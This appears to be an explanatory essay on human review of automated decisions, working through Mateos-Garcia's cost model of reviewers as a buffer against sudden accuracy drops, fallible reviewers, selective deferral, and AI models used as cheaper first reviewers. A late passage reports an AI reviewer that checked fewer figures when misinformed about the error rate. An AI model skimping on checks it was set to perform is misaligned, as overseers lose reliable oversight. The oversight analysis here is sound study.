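# Human review of automated decisions as a buffer against sudden errors and late or hidden harms

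## What a human in the loop is and why it is called a buffer

A human in the loop is a person who checks the decisions of an automated system and can change them before or soon after they take effect. Organisations employ such people where software makes more decisions than staff could make by hand, as in welfare offices, banks and online platforms. A large video service, for example, hosts millions of videos, so its engineers write an algorithm to choose which advert to show with each one. The algorithm might use the past performance of similar adverts and what the service knows about the viewers. If the advert suits the video and the viewer, the viewer may buy the product, which earns money for the advertiser, the maker of the video and the service. A bad match may offend the viewer and put the advertiser's name beside a video it would never have paid to support.

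An employee could approve every match before the advert runs. Or an employee could watch the matches go out and step in only when something looks wrong, as a human on the loop. Or a manager could set the matching rules and later review totals, such as complaints per million adverts, without looking at any single match. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) call the manager's position "over the loop" and describe how each position usually fails. People who approve everything begin to rubber-stamp when the volume is high, people who watch for exceptions lose vigilance, and people who review totals learn late that accuracy has drifted or that someone has been harmed.

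The volume of material largely determines where in the process an organisation can place human reviewers. In March 2017 users were uploading more than 400 hours of video to YouTube every minute, according to *Expanded safeguards for advertisers*, a statement by the chief business officer of Google, YouTube's owner (Schindler, 2017). At that rate, 24,000 people would have had to watch around the clock to see each video once. Google therefore screens mostly with software. According to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*, the company blocked or removed 8.3 billion adverts in a year, over 99% of them before anyone saw them. As many as 83 million could therefore have been seen before Google removed them. According to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*, the software's speed frees safety staff for cases that need human judgement. These figures cover bad adverts,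 not respectable adverts shown beside bad videos, and they exclude any bad adverts that both the software and the staff missed.

Writers disagree about where "in the loop" ends and "on the loop" begins. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, place a person in the loop if no decision is issued until that person acts, and on the loop if decisions are issued by default and the person can only stop or alter them. An employee who checks one advert in fifty after it has started to run is on the loop by this test. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define a human in the loop more widely, as an individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision, and include some people whom others would place on the loop. The wider definition is more useful for weighing costs, because the reviewer examines one decision, judges it and can reverse it, and this work is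 the same whether the advert is waiting or already running. Such a reviewer also examines decisions that show no sign of trouble, which someone who only watches for exceptions may never open.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises grave actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses help train the system. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue that writers use the phrase to suggest a safety that most deployed decision systems lack, much as companies use "greenwashing" to appear environmentally friendly. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, likewise warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person does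 not in itself produce better outcomes.

### Reasons for involving a person

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they require a human in the loop, such as slowing a system down or preserving somebody's job. Two of the nine relate directly to the idea of a buffer.

One is correcting errors. The unemployment agency of the US state of Michigan used a program called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. As Crootof and colleagues recount, MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, and, when they didn't answer, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. No employee reviewed these cases. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of the findings that a person had reviewed. The comparison is rough because the reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, and 44%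 is still a high error rate. Michigan settled a class action by agreeing to involve a person in every fraud determination.

The other role is resilience, meaning that the person serves as a backstop when the system malfunctions. The standard example is a pilot who takes over from an autopilot that has put the aircraft into a dive. Error correction is useful in routine operation, but a backstop may not be needed for years, and anyone looking at those years alone would see the person's salary and no benefit.

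Accountability and dignity are separate reasons for putting a person in the loop. Some rules require a person so that somebody answers for the decision. This can go wrong when the person has no real power over the outcome. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses M.C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame while a faulty system stays in use. The argument from dignity is that letting a machine settle a serious matter in someone's life treats that person as an object. A calculation of errors avoided and wages paid captures neither concern. Someone who believes a defendant is owed a human judge will not change their mind because software makes fewer mistakes.

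### Mateos-Garcia's argument

The economist Juan Mateos-Garcia, of the British innovation foundation Nesta, made the case for a buffer in *To err is algorithm*, published on the website Robohub in May 2017. His main inspiration was a 1985 paper by Raj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz that modelled how organisations with different structures cope with human error. In their model, hierarchies reject more good projects and flat organisations accept more bad ones, so the best structure depends on the circumstances. Mateos-Garcia replaced the fallible employee in the model with an algorithm. He used the model again that October in a working paper, *To Err is Algorithm* (2017). In both versions he warns that the cost of supervision may limit how many decisions an organisation can afford to automate.

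Accuracy is the share of an algorithm's decisions that are correct. If 990 of 1,000 adverts suit their videos, accuracy is 0.99. The reward is what the organisation gains from a correct decision, and the penalty is what it loses from a wrong one. For example, a video service loses income when a viewer sees an offensive advert and stops using the service.

Mateos-Garcia claims that human review is worthwhile when an algorithm's errors are frequent or serious. If the algorithm is nearly always right, reviewers spend their time confirming good decisions, and if a mistake hardly matters, correcting it gains little. For example, an employee should check for errors in a nuclear power station, but poor suggestions on a television website are not worth the attention. The case for review is stronger when reviewers are cheap and quick. He also derives an inequality that gives the condition under which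 review is worthwhile.

He then argues that an organisation should keep some people in the loop even where penalties are low, because accuracy can fall. In the Robohub post he calls their work "a buffer against sudden declines in performance". Suppose a service makes a million matches a day, and reviewers check a random tenth of them and catch every error they see. At an accuracy of 0.99, the service makes 10,000 errors a day and the reviewers correct 1,000. If accuracy drops overnight to 0.90, the service makes 100,000 errors a day and the reviewers correct 10,000 with the same number of checks. The value of their work rises tenfold as soon as accuracy falls, without any new decision by management.

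On the same figures, the buffer is thin, since reviewers missed 9,000 errors a day before the drop and miss 90,000 a day after it. Most of the protection has to come from reviewers raising the alarm, which Mateos-Garcia also expects of them. An employee who finds ten times as many errors as the day before has good grounds for asking someone to stop the algorithm. Mateos-Garcia compares this to "voice" in the work of the economist Albert Hirschman, who distinguished people who complain about a decline in quality from people who leave. Reviewers can complain before customers leave. All this assumes that reviewers recognise errors reliably, which Mateos-Garcia himself calls a very strong assumption.

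These two claims are in some tension. An organisation that applied the cost test strictly would dismiss its reviewers when its algorithm was performing well and mistakes cost little, and would then have nobody to notice when the algorithm got worse. Keeping them is more like buying insurance, and whether it is worth the money depends on how often accuracy drops and whether something cheaper would reveal the drop as quickly. User reports are one possibility, and they cost the company little, but, as Mateos-Garcia points out, people have to come across the offending material before they can report it, and some of it is horrendous.

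Mateos-Garcia suggests that human review could be particularly important when the penalties for errors are delayed, hidden or hard to measure, and that costs to society may justify stronger regulation as well as more supervision. He does not explain why review should matter more in these cases, but one reason is that organisations often learn about their mistakes from the consequences, such as complaints and lost sales. When the consequences take months to appear or fall on somebody else, organisations lose that source of information. A reviewer looks at the decision itself and can see today that a charity's advert is running beside a hate video, whether or not the charity ever finds out. Review loses this advantage when the error cannot be recognised by looking at the decision.

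### Adverts beside hate videos

Mateos-Garcia was writing two months after several advertisers withdrew from YouTube. According to MarTech's *Timeline*, the Guardian reported on 16 March 2017 that it had withdrawn its advertising from Google and YouTube after its adverts appeared beside extremist material. Fortune's *British Government Halts YouTube Ads After Some Appear Next to Extremist Videos* (2017) reports that the British government suspended its YouTube advertising the next day, following a report in the Times, and that the retailers Sainsbury's and Argos also withdrew. Google apologised within days, and Schindler promised to hire "significant numbers of people" to review questionable content. YouTube later stopped placing adverts on some material below a threshold of ten thousand views. Mateos-Garcia interpreted this as a company giving up decisions whose small rewards no longer justified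 the risk.

The episode is his example of delayed harm, meaning harm that appears long after the decision that caused it. Each misplaced advert had looked trivial. In a conference speech, Brittin (2017, *Why Google Europe chief Matt Brittin is sorry about extremist content*) told advertisers that those affected had generally found "a handful of impressions, and pennies not pounds". That may well have been true of each account, but the harm came when brands noticed the pattern and left together.

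The case is weaker evidence for a buffer against sudden drops in accuracy than it looks. Neither Google's statements nor the news reports show that the matching algorithm became less accurate in March 2017, and a steady rate of errors could have caused the same revolt. Google also already had reviewers. Brittin told the same audience that the company reviewed 98% of flagged content within 24 hours, but this did not help with videos that nobody had flagged.

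The problem has continued since the boycott. The Global Disinformation Index's *Monetising Hate* (2026) examined 100 English-language channels that the organisation itself classifies as publishing hate speech. The organisation estimates that they would bring in $13.3 million in advertising revenue in 2026, of which YouTube would keep about $6 million. Woods (2026), in *Hate Speech Still Pays on YouTube*, thinks this is too little money to explain weak enforcement, given that YouTube took in $60 billion in 2025. He finds it more plausible that enforcement takes staff and time and loses the goodwill of video makers, while inaction does the company little harm. He also stresses how little anyone outside the company can find out. Yet in June 2026 the Media Rating Council, an industry body, renewed YouTube's brand-safety accreditation for a sixth year, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Earns MRC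 Brand-Safety Accreditation For Shorts* (2026). The two findings are compatible, because a reviewer over the loop can approve a system as a whole while a hundred channels within it keep earning money.

### Hidden and hard-to-measure harm

Hidden harm is harm that the organisation making the decision does not see, or does not trace to the decision. Mateos-Garcia mentions self-fulfilling prophecies as one source. Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts that older viewers have no interest in running shoes and stops showing them the adverts. Those viewers then never click on one, so the company's records appear to support the prediction. He also includes costs that people outside the organisation bear. An error can look profitable in a company's accounts because they leave out these costs.

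Hard-to-measure harm is harm that people know is possible but cannot reliably estimate. The Robohub post gives the example of false news that circulated on social media around the 2016 US election. An algorithm that cannot tell a hoax from a true report may recommend the hoax to a million people. Some of them may vote differently or trust the press less, though most may scroll past. Facebook could count the clicks but could not measure the harm. Before the 2017 British election, politicians nevertheless demanded that the company check stories as they went viral and block or label the false ones, without waiting for users to report them. This is much harder for a reviewer than the advert case, because a false story can look exactly like a true one.

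The categories overlap. For example, a false story about a vaccine might cause harm years later, in a clinic unconnected to the platform, and to an extent no one can calculate.

Mateos-Garcia's argument leaves several questions open. How accurate must an algorithm be before checking its decisions costs more than it saves, and how many checks does it take to notice a sudden drop in accuracy in time to act? Do reviewers catch errors, and how often do they change correct decisions to wrong ones? How could an organisation discover harm that appears late or affects strangers, what can researchers establish about the damage from misinformation, and when does such harm justify making review a legal duty? Some laws already require review, so what do they require of the reviewer and of those who are supposed to track the harm?

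## When checking an algorithm's decisions is worth the cost

Suppose that matching an advert to the right video earns a video service $1, and that matching it to the wrong one costs the service $9 in lost viewers and advertisers. These amounts are the reward r and the penalty p. If the algorithm's accuracy is a, the service earns the reward on a share a of decisions and incurs the penalty on the rest. An unchecked decision is therefore worth, on average,

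ar − (1 − a)p

At an accuracy of 98%, this comes to 98 cents minus 18 cents, or 80 cents. At 90%, the gains and losses cancel out, and below that the service would do better to switch the algorithm off and show no adverts.

Now the service hires people to check a share k of the decisions, which is the coverage. Assume for the moment that they recognise and correct every error they look at. The decisions that were right from the start still bring in ar. A share k of the errors reaches a reviewer and becomes correct, which adds (1 − a)kr. The remaining errors get past and incur the penalty, which subtracts (1 − a)(1 − k)p. The service also pays the reviewers an amount c(k) that depends on how much they check. A decision is then worth

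ar + (1 − a)kr − (1 − a)(1 − k)p − c(k)

Subtracting the value of an unchecked decision leaves the gain from review:

(r + p)(1 − a)k − c(k)

The reward and the penalty appear together because correcting an error earns the reward and avoids the penalty. In the example, each correction is worth $10.

Mateos-Garcia reaches the same condition in the Robohub post, but his fourth equation has k in the penalty term where (1 − k) belongs. As written, it implies that a service would pay no penalties if it had no reviewers and all of them if it checked everything. His sixth equation has the correct term, and his conclusion follows from the corrected form.

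If every check costs the same amount c, the gain becomes k[(r + p)(1 − a) − c]. It is positive when

a < 1 − c/(r + p)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. If a check costs 50 cents (two minutes of work at $15 an hour) and catching an error saves $10, the break-even accuracy is 1 − 0.5/10, or 95%. At 98% accuracy, one check in fifty finds an error, so the average check saves 20 cents but costs 50, for a net loss of 30 cents. At 80% accuracy, one check in five finds an error, so the average check saves $2, for a net gain of $1.50.

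Higher stakes raise the break-even point. It would be 99.95% with a penalty of $999 and 75% with a penalty of $1, figures that illustrate Mateos-Garcia's contrast between nuclear power stations and television recommendations. A manager can also use the formula to find the most worth paying for a check, which is 20 cents at 98% accuracy. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a similar cost ceiling for cases that are ambiguous to software.

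The share of decisions checked has no effect on the break-even point. With a constant cost per check, either every check pays for itself or none does, so the best choice under the model is to check everything or nothing. Partial checking makes sense only if extra checks become more expensive, for example because staff work overtime, or if some decisions are more worth checking than others.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

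Real reviewers miss errors, and they sometimes change a correct decision into a wrong one, which is a false override. Let d be the share of errors that they catch and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly override. A check then repairs an error with probability d(1 − a) and creates one with probability fa. Each repair gains r + p and each false override loses the same amount, so a check gains

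(r + p)[d(1 − a) − fa] − c

Suppose reviewers catch 70% of errors and override 2% of correct decisions. These figures are illustrative, and measured catch rates vary a good deal between tasks. If an algorithm is 98% accurate, 20 of every 1,000 decisions are wrong. The reviewers would fix 14 of those errors but override about 20 correct decisions, lowering accuracy to 97.4%, so even free review would make the service worse. If the algorithm is 80% accurate, the same reviewers would fix 140 errors and override 16 correct decisions, raising accuracy to 92.4%.

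| Accuracy | Value of an unchecked decision | Gain per check, perfect reviewer | Gain per check, fallible reviewer | Gain per check, fallible and unpaid reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −$1.00 | +$1.50 | +$0.74 | +$1.24 |
| 90% | $0.00 | +$0.50 | +$0.02 | +$0.52 |
| 95% | +$0.50 | $0.00 | −$0.34 | +$0.16 |
| 98% | +$0.80 | −$0.30 | −$0.56 | −$0.06 |
| 99% | +$0.90 | −$0.40 | −$0.63 | −$0.13 |

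With these reviewers, break-even accuracy falls from 95% to about 90.3%. Above 97.2% accuracy, which is d/(d + f), no wage is low enough to make the checks worthwhile. The false override rate matters so much at high accuracy because nearly every decision reviewers see is correct, and each one is a chance to introduce an error.

At 80% accuracy, review improves the result of each decision by 74 cents, but an unchecked decision loses $1, so the service still loses 26 cents on each one and would do better to stop. If stopping costs nothing, review by these people is the best choice only when accuracy is between about 89.3% and 90.3%. Below that range the service should switch the algorithm off, and above it the service should let the algorithm run unchecked. The range is wider where stopping is not an option. A welfare office, for example, has to decide its claims, so it has to compare review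 with alternatives such as deciding every claim by hand.

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. A person should review a figure if the probability that the software read it correctly is below 1 − r_H − c/L, where L is the loss from an error, corresponding to r + p, and r_H is the chance that the figure is still wrong after review, whether the reviewer missed an error or introduced one. If reviewers are poor enough or expensive enough, the threshold drops to zero and no figure is worth reviewing. Lonkar wants organisations to record how often reviewers change correct output, instead of assuming that human review makes a process safe. The paper is theoretical and has no measurements of its own.

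In both formulas, each reviewer has a fixed catch rate. In Lijo's model (2026, *Counting the Bandages*), the catch rate rises with the time the organisation spends checking each draft, and an error takes five minutes to find on average. He supposes that an error takes ten minutes to repair if the checker finds it and ten hours if nobody does. Checking then saves time on average as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

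Above that rate, a checker who knows how often the software errs should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% contain errors, and about 4 minutes if 2% do. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. Under these assumptions, better software saves the checker time but does not make the finished work more accurate until it is good enough to need no checking. Making errors easier to find, for instance by showing the source of each number, reduces how many get through.

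The result depends on knowing the error rate. A checker who believes that 1% of drafts contain errors when the true share is 10% will look at each for less than a minute. Lijo calculates that this saves the checker about 12 minutes but loses the organisation 33.5 minutes overall, once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor of ten wastes less time, about 7 minutes.

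### Sending only some cases to a person

An algorithm that is 98% accurate on average can be far less reliable on some decisions. Suppose it is unsure about a tenth of its matches and gets 85% of those right. Then 1,000 matches contain 20 errors, 15 of them among the 100 doubtful matches. Checking a random match still loses 30 cents, but having a perfect reviewer check a doubtful one gains $1. The fallible reviewers described above would gain 38 cents. Average accuracy above break-even is therefore a reason to stop random checks, but checking some groups of decisions may still be worthwhile.

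Selective review applies the cost test to one case at a time. A reviewer who never makes mistakes should check a decision if the probability that it is wrong, multiplied by the value of correcting it, exceeds the cost of the check. If a check costs 50 cents, a decision with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong is worth checking when the error would cost $1,000, but one with a 40% chance of being wrong is not when only $1 is at stake. The idea goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of when a recognition system should decline to decide.

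*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) applied such rules to software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. In its main scenario, a missed warm day costs 100 times as much as an expert's review, and a false alarm costs three times as much as a review. A prediction that the river is safe should therefore go to an expert if its chance of error exceeds 1%, while a prediction of danger needs review only if that chance exceeds 33%. Chow's rule sent 31% of days to a simulated expert who was always right. The daily cost under this rule was 0.416 times the cost of one review, compared with 0.596 times for the best fully automatic rule.

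Yu and colleagues' more elaborate method for estimating risk sent more days to review and cost more than Chow's rule. When they lowered the cost of a missed warm day to that of five reviews, their method cost slightly more than automation alone. They also show that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the software on the cases they review, which in their data required an accuracy of about 93%. A simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time made the final decisions less accurate than the software's own.

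Experimental evidence supports dividing the work this way. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy lets the AI decide where it is confident and gives people the uncertain cases. Showing those people the AI's prediction added almost nothing. People also made less effort when they saw a confident prediction, so sending them the confident cases would be less useful than you would expect from the error rate alone.

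Selective review can miss errors because it relies on the algorithm's own confidence to flag them. In the example above, five errors per 1,000 are among the high-confidence matches, which no reviewer sees. One might be a hate video with a bland title and a new slang term in place of a banned word. The number of missed errors can grow quickly when conditions change. When Yu and colleagues moved their software to ten other river stations without retraining it, between 34% and 83% of its predictions were wrong, but Chow's rule sent only 8% to 36% of days to the expert. The software made far more errors but still assigned high confidence to most of its answers.

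An AI's confidence can also be uninformative in the cases where a second opinion would help. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, had 23 expert quiz players compete in teams with AI agents. The teams did better than people or AI alone. But when a player and the AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was hardly better than chance at predicting whether the AI was right.

One safeguard is to detect unfamiliar inputs separately and send them to a person, however confident the algorithm is. When Yu and colleagues tried this, the detector marked every day at every new station as unfamiliar. This was safe, but a person would have had to check everything until somebody retrained the software. Another safeguard is to check a random sample of the confident decisions. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, point out that errors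 which must not happen are often rare and therefore hard to find even in a representative sample. If ten decisions in a million are disastrous and reviewers check one in a hundred, they have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the ten.

### Whether review costs limit scale

Mateos-Garcia warns that review costs may limit automation because a data scientist who improves an algorithm improves millions of decisions at once, while a reviewer has to check them one by one. As the number of decisions grows, reviewers take up a larger share of the wage bill. His example in the Robohub post was Facebook, which had just announced that it would hire 3,000 people to moderate content, almost a fifth of its workforce at the time. In the advert example, if there were a million matches a day, checking a tenth of them at two minutes each would take about 420 people working eight-hour shifts. With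 ten million matches a day, it would take about 4,200.

Checking decisions one at a time does not by itself limit how many a service can make. Ten times as many decisions require ten times as many reviewers, but they also contain ten times as many errors to correct. If review is worth the cost for a thousand decisions, it is also worth it for a billion, provided the figures per decision stay the same. But review does set a minimum cost per decision. A service that spends 50 cents checking each decision cannot make one for less than 50 cents, however cheap the software becomes. Growth stops when the next decision is worth less than that minimum, when accuracy falls, or when the organisation has to pay more to find reviewers.

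Mateos-Garcia assumes that accuracy falls as volume grows, because more unusual cases arrive and more people try to game a popular algorithm. He calls this his prior, so it is an expectation rather than a finding. His formula for the value of one more decision also contains an error. The first term should be kr, not r, and the mistake makes expansion look more attractive than it is whenever some decisions go unchecked. Correcting it would make an organisation stop growing sooner, but doesn't affect his reasons for expecting a limit.

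The idea that fallibility depends partly on budget comes from the paper that inspired him, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). In it, Sah and Stiglitz imagined two people who judge projects and sometimes get them wrong. Suppose each accepts 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. In a hierarchy, both must approve a project, so 81% of good projects and 4% of bad ones go ahead. In a flat organisation, which they call a polyarchy, either person can approve a project, so 99% of good projects and 36% of bad ones go ahead.

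A second approval is more valuable when bad projects are common and cause large losses, the same two conditions that favour review in Mateos-Garcia's model. A reviewer who may only stop adverts that an algorithm has approved is the upper level of a hierarchy and cannot rescue a good advert that the algorithm has blocked. Sah and Stiglitz also prove that enough fallible people, suitably arranged, could make almost perfect decisions if each judges independently and better than chance. Cost prevents this, because each added level brings a smaller improvement while the organisation's cost rises quickly.

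Review also limits how much time automation can save. In OpenAI's GDPval test, AI models carry out professional tasks and experts examine the results. Lijo calculates from its data that GPT-5, a model from 2025, could speed up the work by at most 3.6 times if an expert reviewed every output, even if the model never made a mistake. More accurate models do not raise that limit unless their work also takes less time to check.

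The best recent evidence on how an organisation copes with this pressure comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. By April 2026 the total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

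The company did not slow down to match its reviewers' capacity. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. This suggests that reviewers spent less time on each one, although an approval without comment can follow a careful reading. In the model's terms, coverage fell, and the catch rate probably fell with it.

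Mateos-Garcia predicted a different outcome. Here, the volume of decisions kept growing and human review shrank. The data also don't show the fall in accuracy that he expected, since the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or declined slightly. One explanation is that many of the changes were already above break-even, in which case the company saved money by reviewing fewer of them. But reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects and any code that becomes harder to maintain. The study also covers a single company, one with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. It leaves open whether the company was right to let review shrink.

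### AI models as cheaper first reviewers

When human time is the main cost of review, an organisation can use a second AI model to check decisions instead. If each check costs half a cent, the break-even accuracy for a perfect reviewer in the advert example rises from 95% to 99.95%. But if the original algorithm were 98% accurate, an AI reviewer that caught 70% of errors and wrongly overrode 2% of correct decisions would still do damage, as unpaid people would, because it would introduce more errors than it corrected.

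The arrangement works much better if the AI reviewer cannot change anything and only passes suspicious decisions to a person. Out of 1,000 decisions at 98% accuracy, it would pass on 14 errors and about 20 correct decisions. Checking these would cost about $17 in wages and $5 for the software. Human reviewers with the same 70% catch rate and 2% false override rate would repair about ten errors, for a net gain of roughly $72. The gain comes from having people check only a few decisions, about two in five of which are wrong. At this accuracy, review by people alone or by the AI alone would not be worth the cost.

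That calculation assumes that the AI reviewer does not share the blind spots of the algorithm it checks, and that the errors it finds are no harder than usual for people to recognise. Even if both assumptions hold, six errors remain that no person sees. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, tested how far an organisation can trust such a reviewer to check answers to questions about financial reports. One AI model wrote the answers, and another scored them and sent weak ones back for revision. They aimed to release answers without human review while keeping errors among them below 5%. Simple rules that released answers after consistently high scores either exceeded that limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

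Cho and Sun then had human experts judge a sample of the answers, and used those judgements to decide how high a score an answer needed and how many attempts the AI could make. As the number of expert judgements grew, the share of answers released without human review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. People still had to handle more than three quarters of the questions, and releasing the rest without review depended on experts having checked a sample first. Cho and Sun also prove that the error rate among released answers can rise as the required score rises.

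Adding more AI reviewers helps less than Sah and Stiglitz's result might suggest, because that result depends on reviewers judging independently. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for one of each. This suggests that adding one AI reviewer to a human review gives a fairly fresh view, but a second AI reviewer partly repeats the first.

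Reviewing a scientific paper is more open-ended than approving an advert, but scientists' experience also suggests that AI review works better as an addition to human review than as a replacement. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of the respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, and 49.4% thought the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

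An AI reviewer can also reduce its checking too soon. Lijo had such a reviewer check short briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When he told it that the AI writing the briefs made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

### Above break-even

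The formula shows how large the conflict is between the cost test and Mateos-Garcia's advice to keep a human in the loop even when penalties are low. If the penalty in the advert example falls from $9 to $1, a check at 98% accuracy saves 4 cents and costs 50. Under the cost test, all the reviewers should then go, including the small team that a cautious manager might want to keep. Selective review only softens this conclusion, because it keeps reviewers just for the groups of decisions where the algorithm's accuracy is still below break-even.

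Before acting on this, the organisation has to check decisions to find out whether accuracy is above break-even. If reviewers find no errors in 59 randomly chosen decisions, the organisation can be 95% confident that accuracy is at least 95%. In Lijo's example, where break-even is an error rate of 0.85%, the same confidence takes 352 drafts without an error. Lonkar puts the number at about 2,995 if errors must be rarer than one in a thousand. The organisation only has to do this once, so it is a reason to keep reviewers for an initial period but not afterwards, unless accuracy might change.

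Suppose the video service has done those checks, knows that its algorithm is 98% accurate, and still pays people to review one in a hundred of its million daily matches. Even if the reviewers never make a mistake, the service loses $3,000 a day on their work. Keeping them is justified only if they provide at least that much value in ways the formula leaves out, such as noticing a sudden fall in accuracy or preventing harm to people outside the company.

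## How accuracy falls suddenly and how human checks can reveal it

An algorithm's accuracy can fall suddenly after a period of reliable work. This is an accuracy drop, and the time until someone recognises it is the detection delay. Suppose the video service makes 100,000 advert matches a day and its algorithm drops from 98% to 80% accuracy. On the earlier figures, the average match goes from earning 80 cents to losing a dollar, so the service is $180,000 a day worse off. Reviewers who shorten the delay by three hours would save about $22,500, enough to pay for months of light checking.

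### Why accuracy falls

An algorithm learns from past data, so it can fail when the world no longer resembles that data. Google Flu Trends, an early example, estimated the spread of flu from people's searches and badly overestimated it in the winter of 2012–13.

A larger and more recent case comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which uses an algorithm to estimate which of its more than 5 million primary care patients are likely to enter hospital or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated its scores for 2016 to 2020. They found no significant change up to 2018, but after that the algorithm became worse at identifying patients at risk. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who entered hospital or died fell from 18.3% in the first year of the study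 to 14.3% in the last. By the end, the algorithm was wrongly flagging about 18,000 more people.

Kolla and colleagues link the decline to the COVID-19 pandemic, when veterans' use of clinics and hospitals changed sharply. The pandemic probably doesn't explain all of the decline, because about two thirds of it had already appeared in the scores from December 2019, whose outcomes the researchers measured in March 2020.

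The share of correct predictions alone would not have revealed the problem, because it was 89.87% in both the first year and the last, according to the study's figures. Fewer veterans entered hospital or died, so the algorithm made fewer correct warnings but correctly gave more patients the all-clear. An organisation therefore has to count each kind of error separately when some kinds are more serious than others.

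Some drops in accuracy are so short that they may end before anyone has counted enough errors to notice. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes MedLog, a system for recording each use of medical AI, and trials of it at several hospitals. At Mount Sinai in New York, software predicts which patients will miss their appointments. During heat waves, storms and floods, more patients than usual stayed away, and a standard measure of how well the software ranks patients by risk fell by up to 13%.

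People can also learn to game an algorithm. A spammer might discover that a video site's software ignores text inside images and put a banned message in one, and others may copy the trick. Mateos-Garcia expects gaming to contribute to falling accuracy, but his Robohub post gives no documented case. Gaming would be especially difficult for reviewers to deal with, because the people doing it are trying to make wrong decisions look right.

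Changes in input data can also cause errors. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses an algorithm to predict which chronic patients will need hospital care within a year, so that nurses can contact them first. In March 2023 Clalit switched to a new laboratory test kit for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase, and the readings gradually moved away from those in the algorithm's training data. *A global log for medical AI* reports that an automatic monitor flagged the change in mid-2023. Without a correction, only about 1% of patients would have had risk scores that were off by more than one percentage point after 18 months, but the same fault in a more influential input could have done more harm. A nurse reading one patient's file would probably not have noticed the change, since each reading looked plausible on its own.

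### When the supplier changes the model

Many organisations rent their AI from another company, which can change the model or the software around it at any time. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how such changes went wrong in August and September 2025. On 5 August, Anthropic began mistakenly sending 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. Some users complained that month, but the company could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change in how it spread traffic across servers made the fault much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

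Anthropic tests its models, has engineers make spot checks and tries changes on a small group of users first, but none of this revealed the fault. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, which is one reason the tests barely detected the damage. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Two other faults overlapped with this one, and their different symptoms made the complaints look random. According to company notices quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), faults in the Opus 4 and 4.1 models lasted 56.5 hours, while the one in Sonnet 4 lasted almost a month.

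Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three more changes, this time to the company's programming tool. In March 2026 the company reduced how much the model reasons by default, to shorten waiting times. Later that month it tried to clear old reasoning from conversations that had been idle for an hour, but a bug made the tool clear the reasoning at every later turn as well, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. In April the company instructed the model to keep its replies short, which made its code worse.

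Anthropic deliberately reduced the reasoning. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results at the lower setting, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and employees who used the tool. An unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions.

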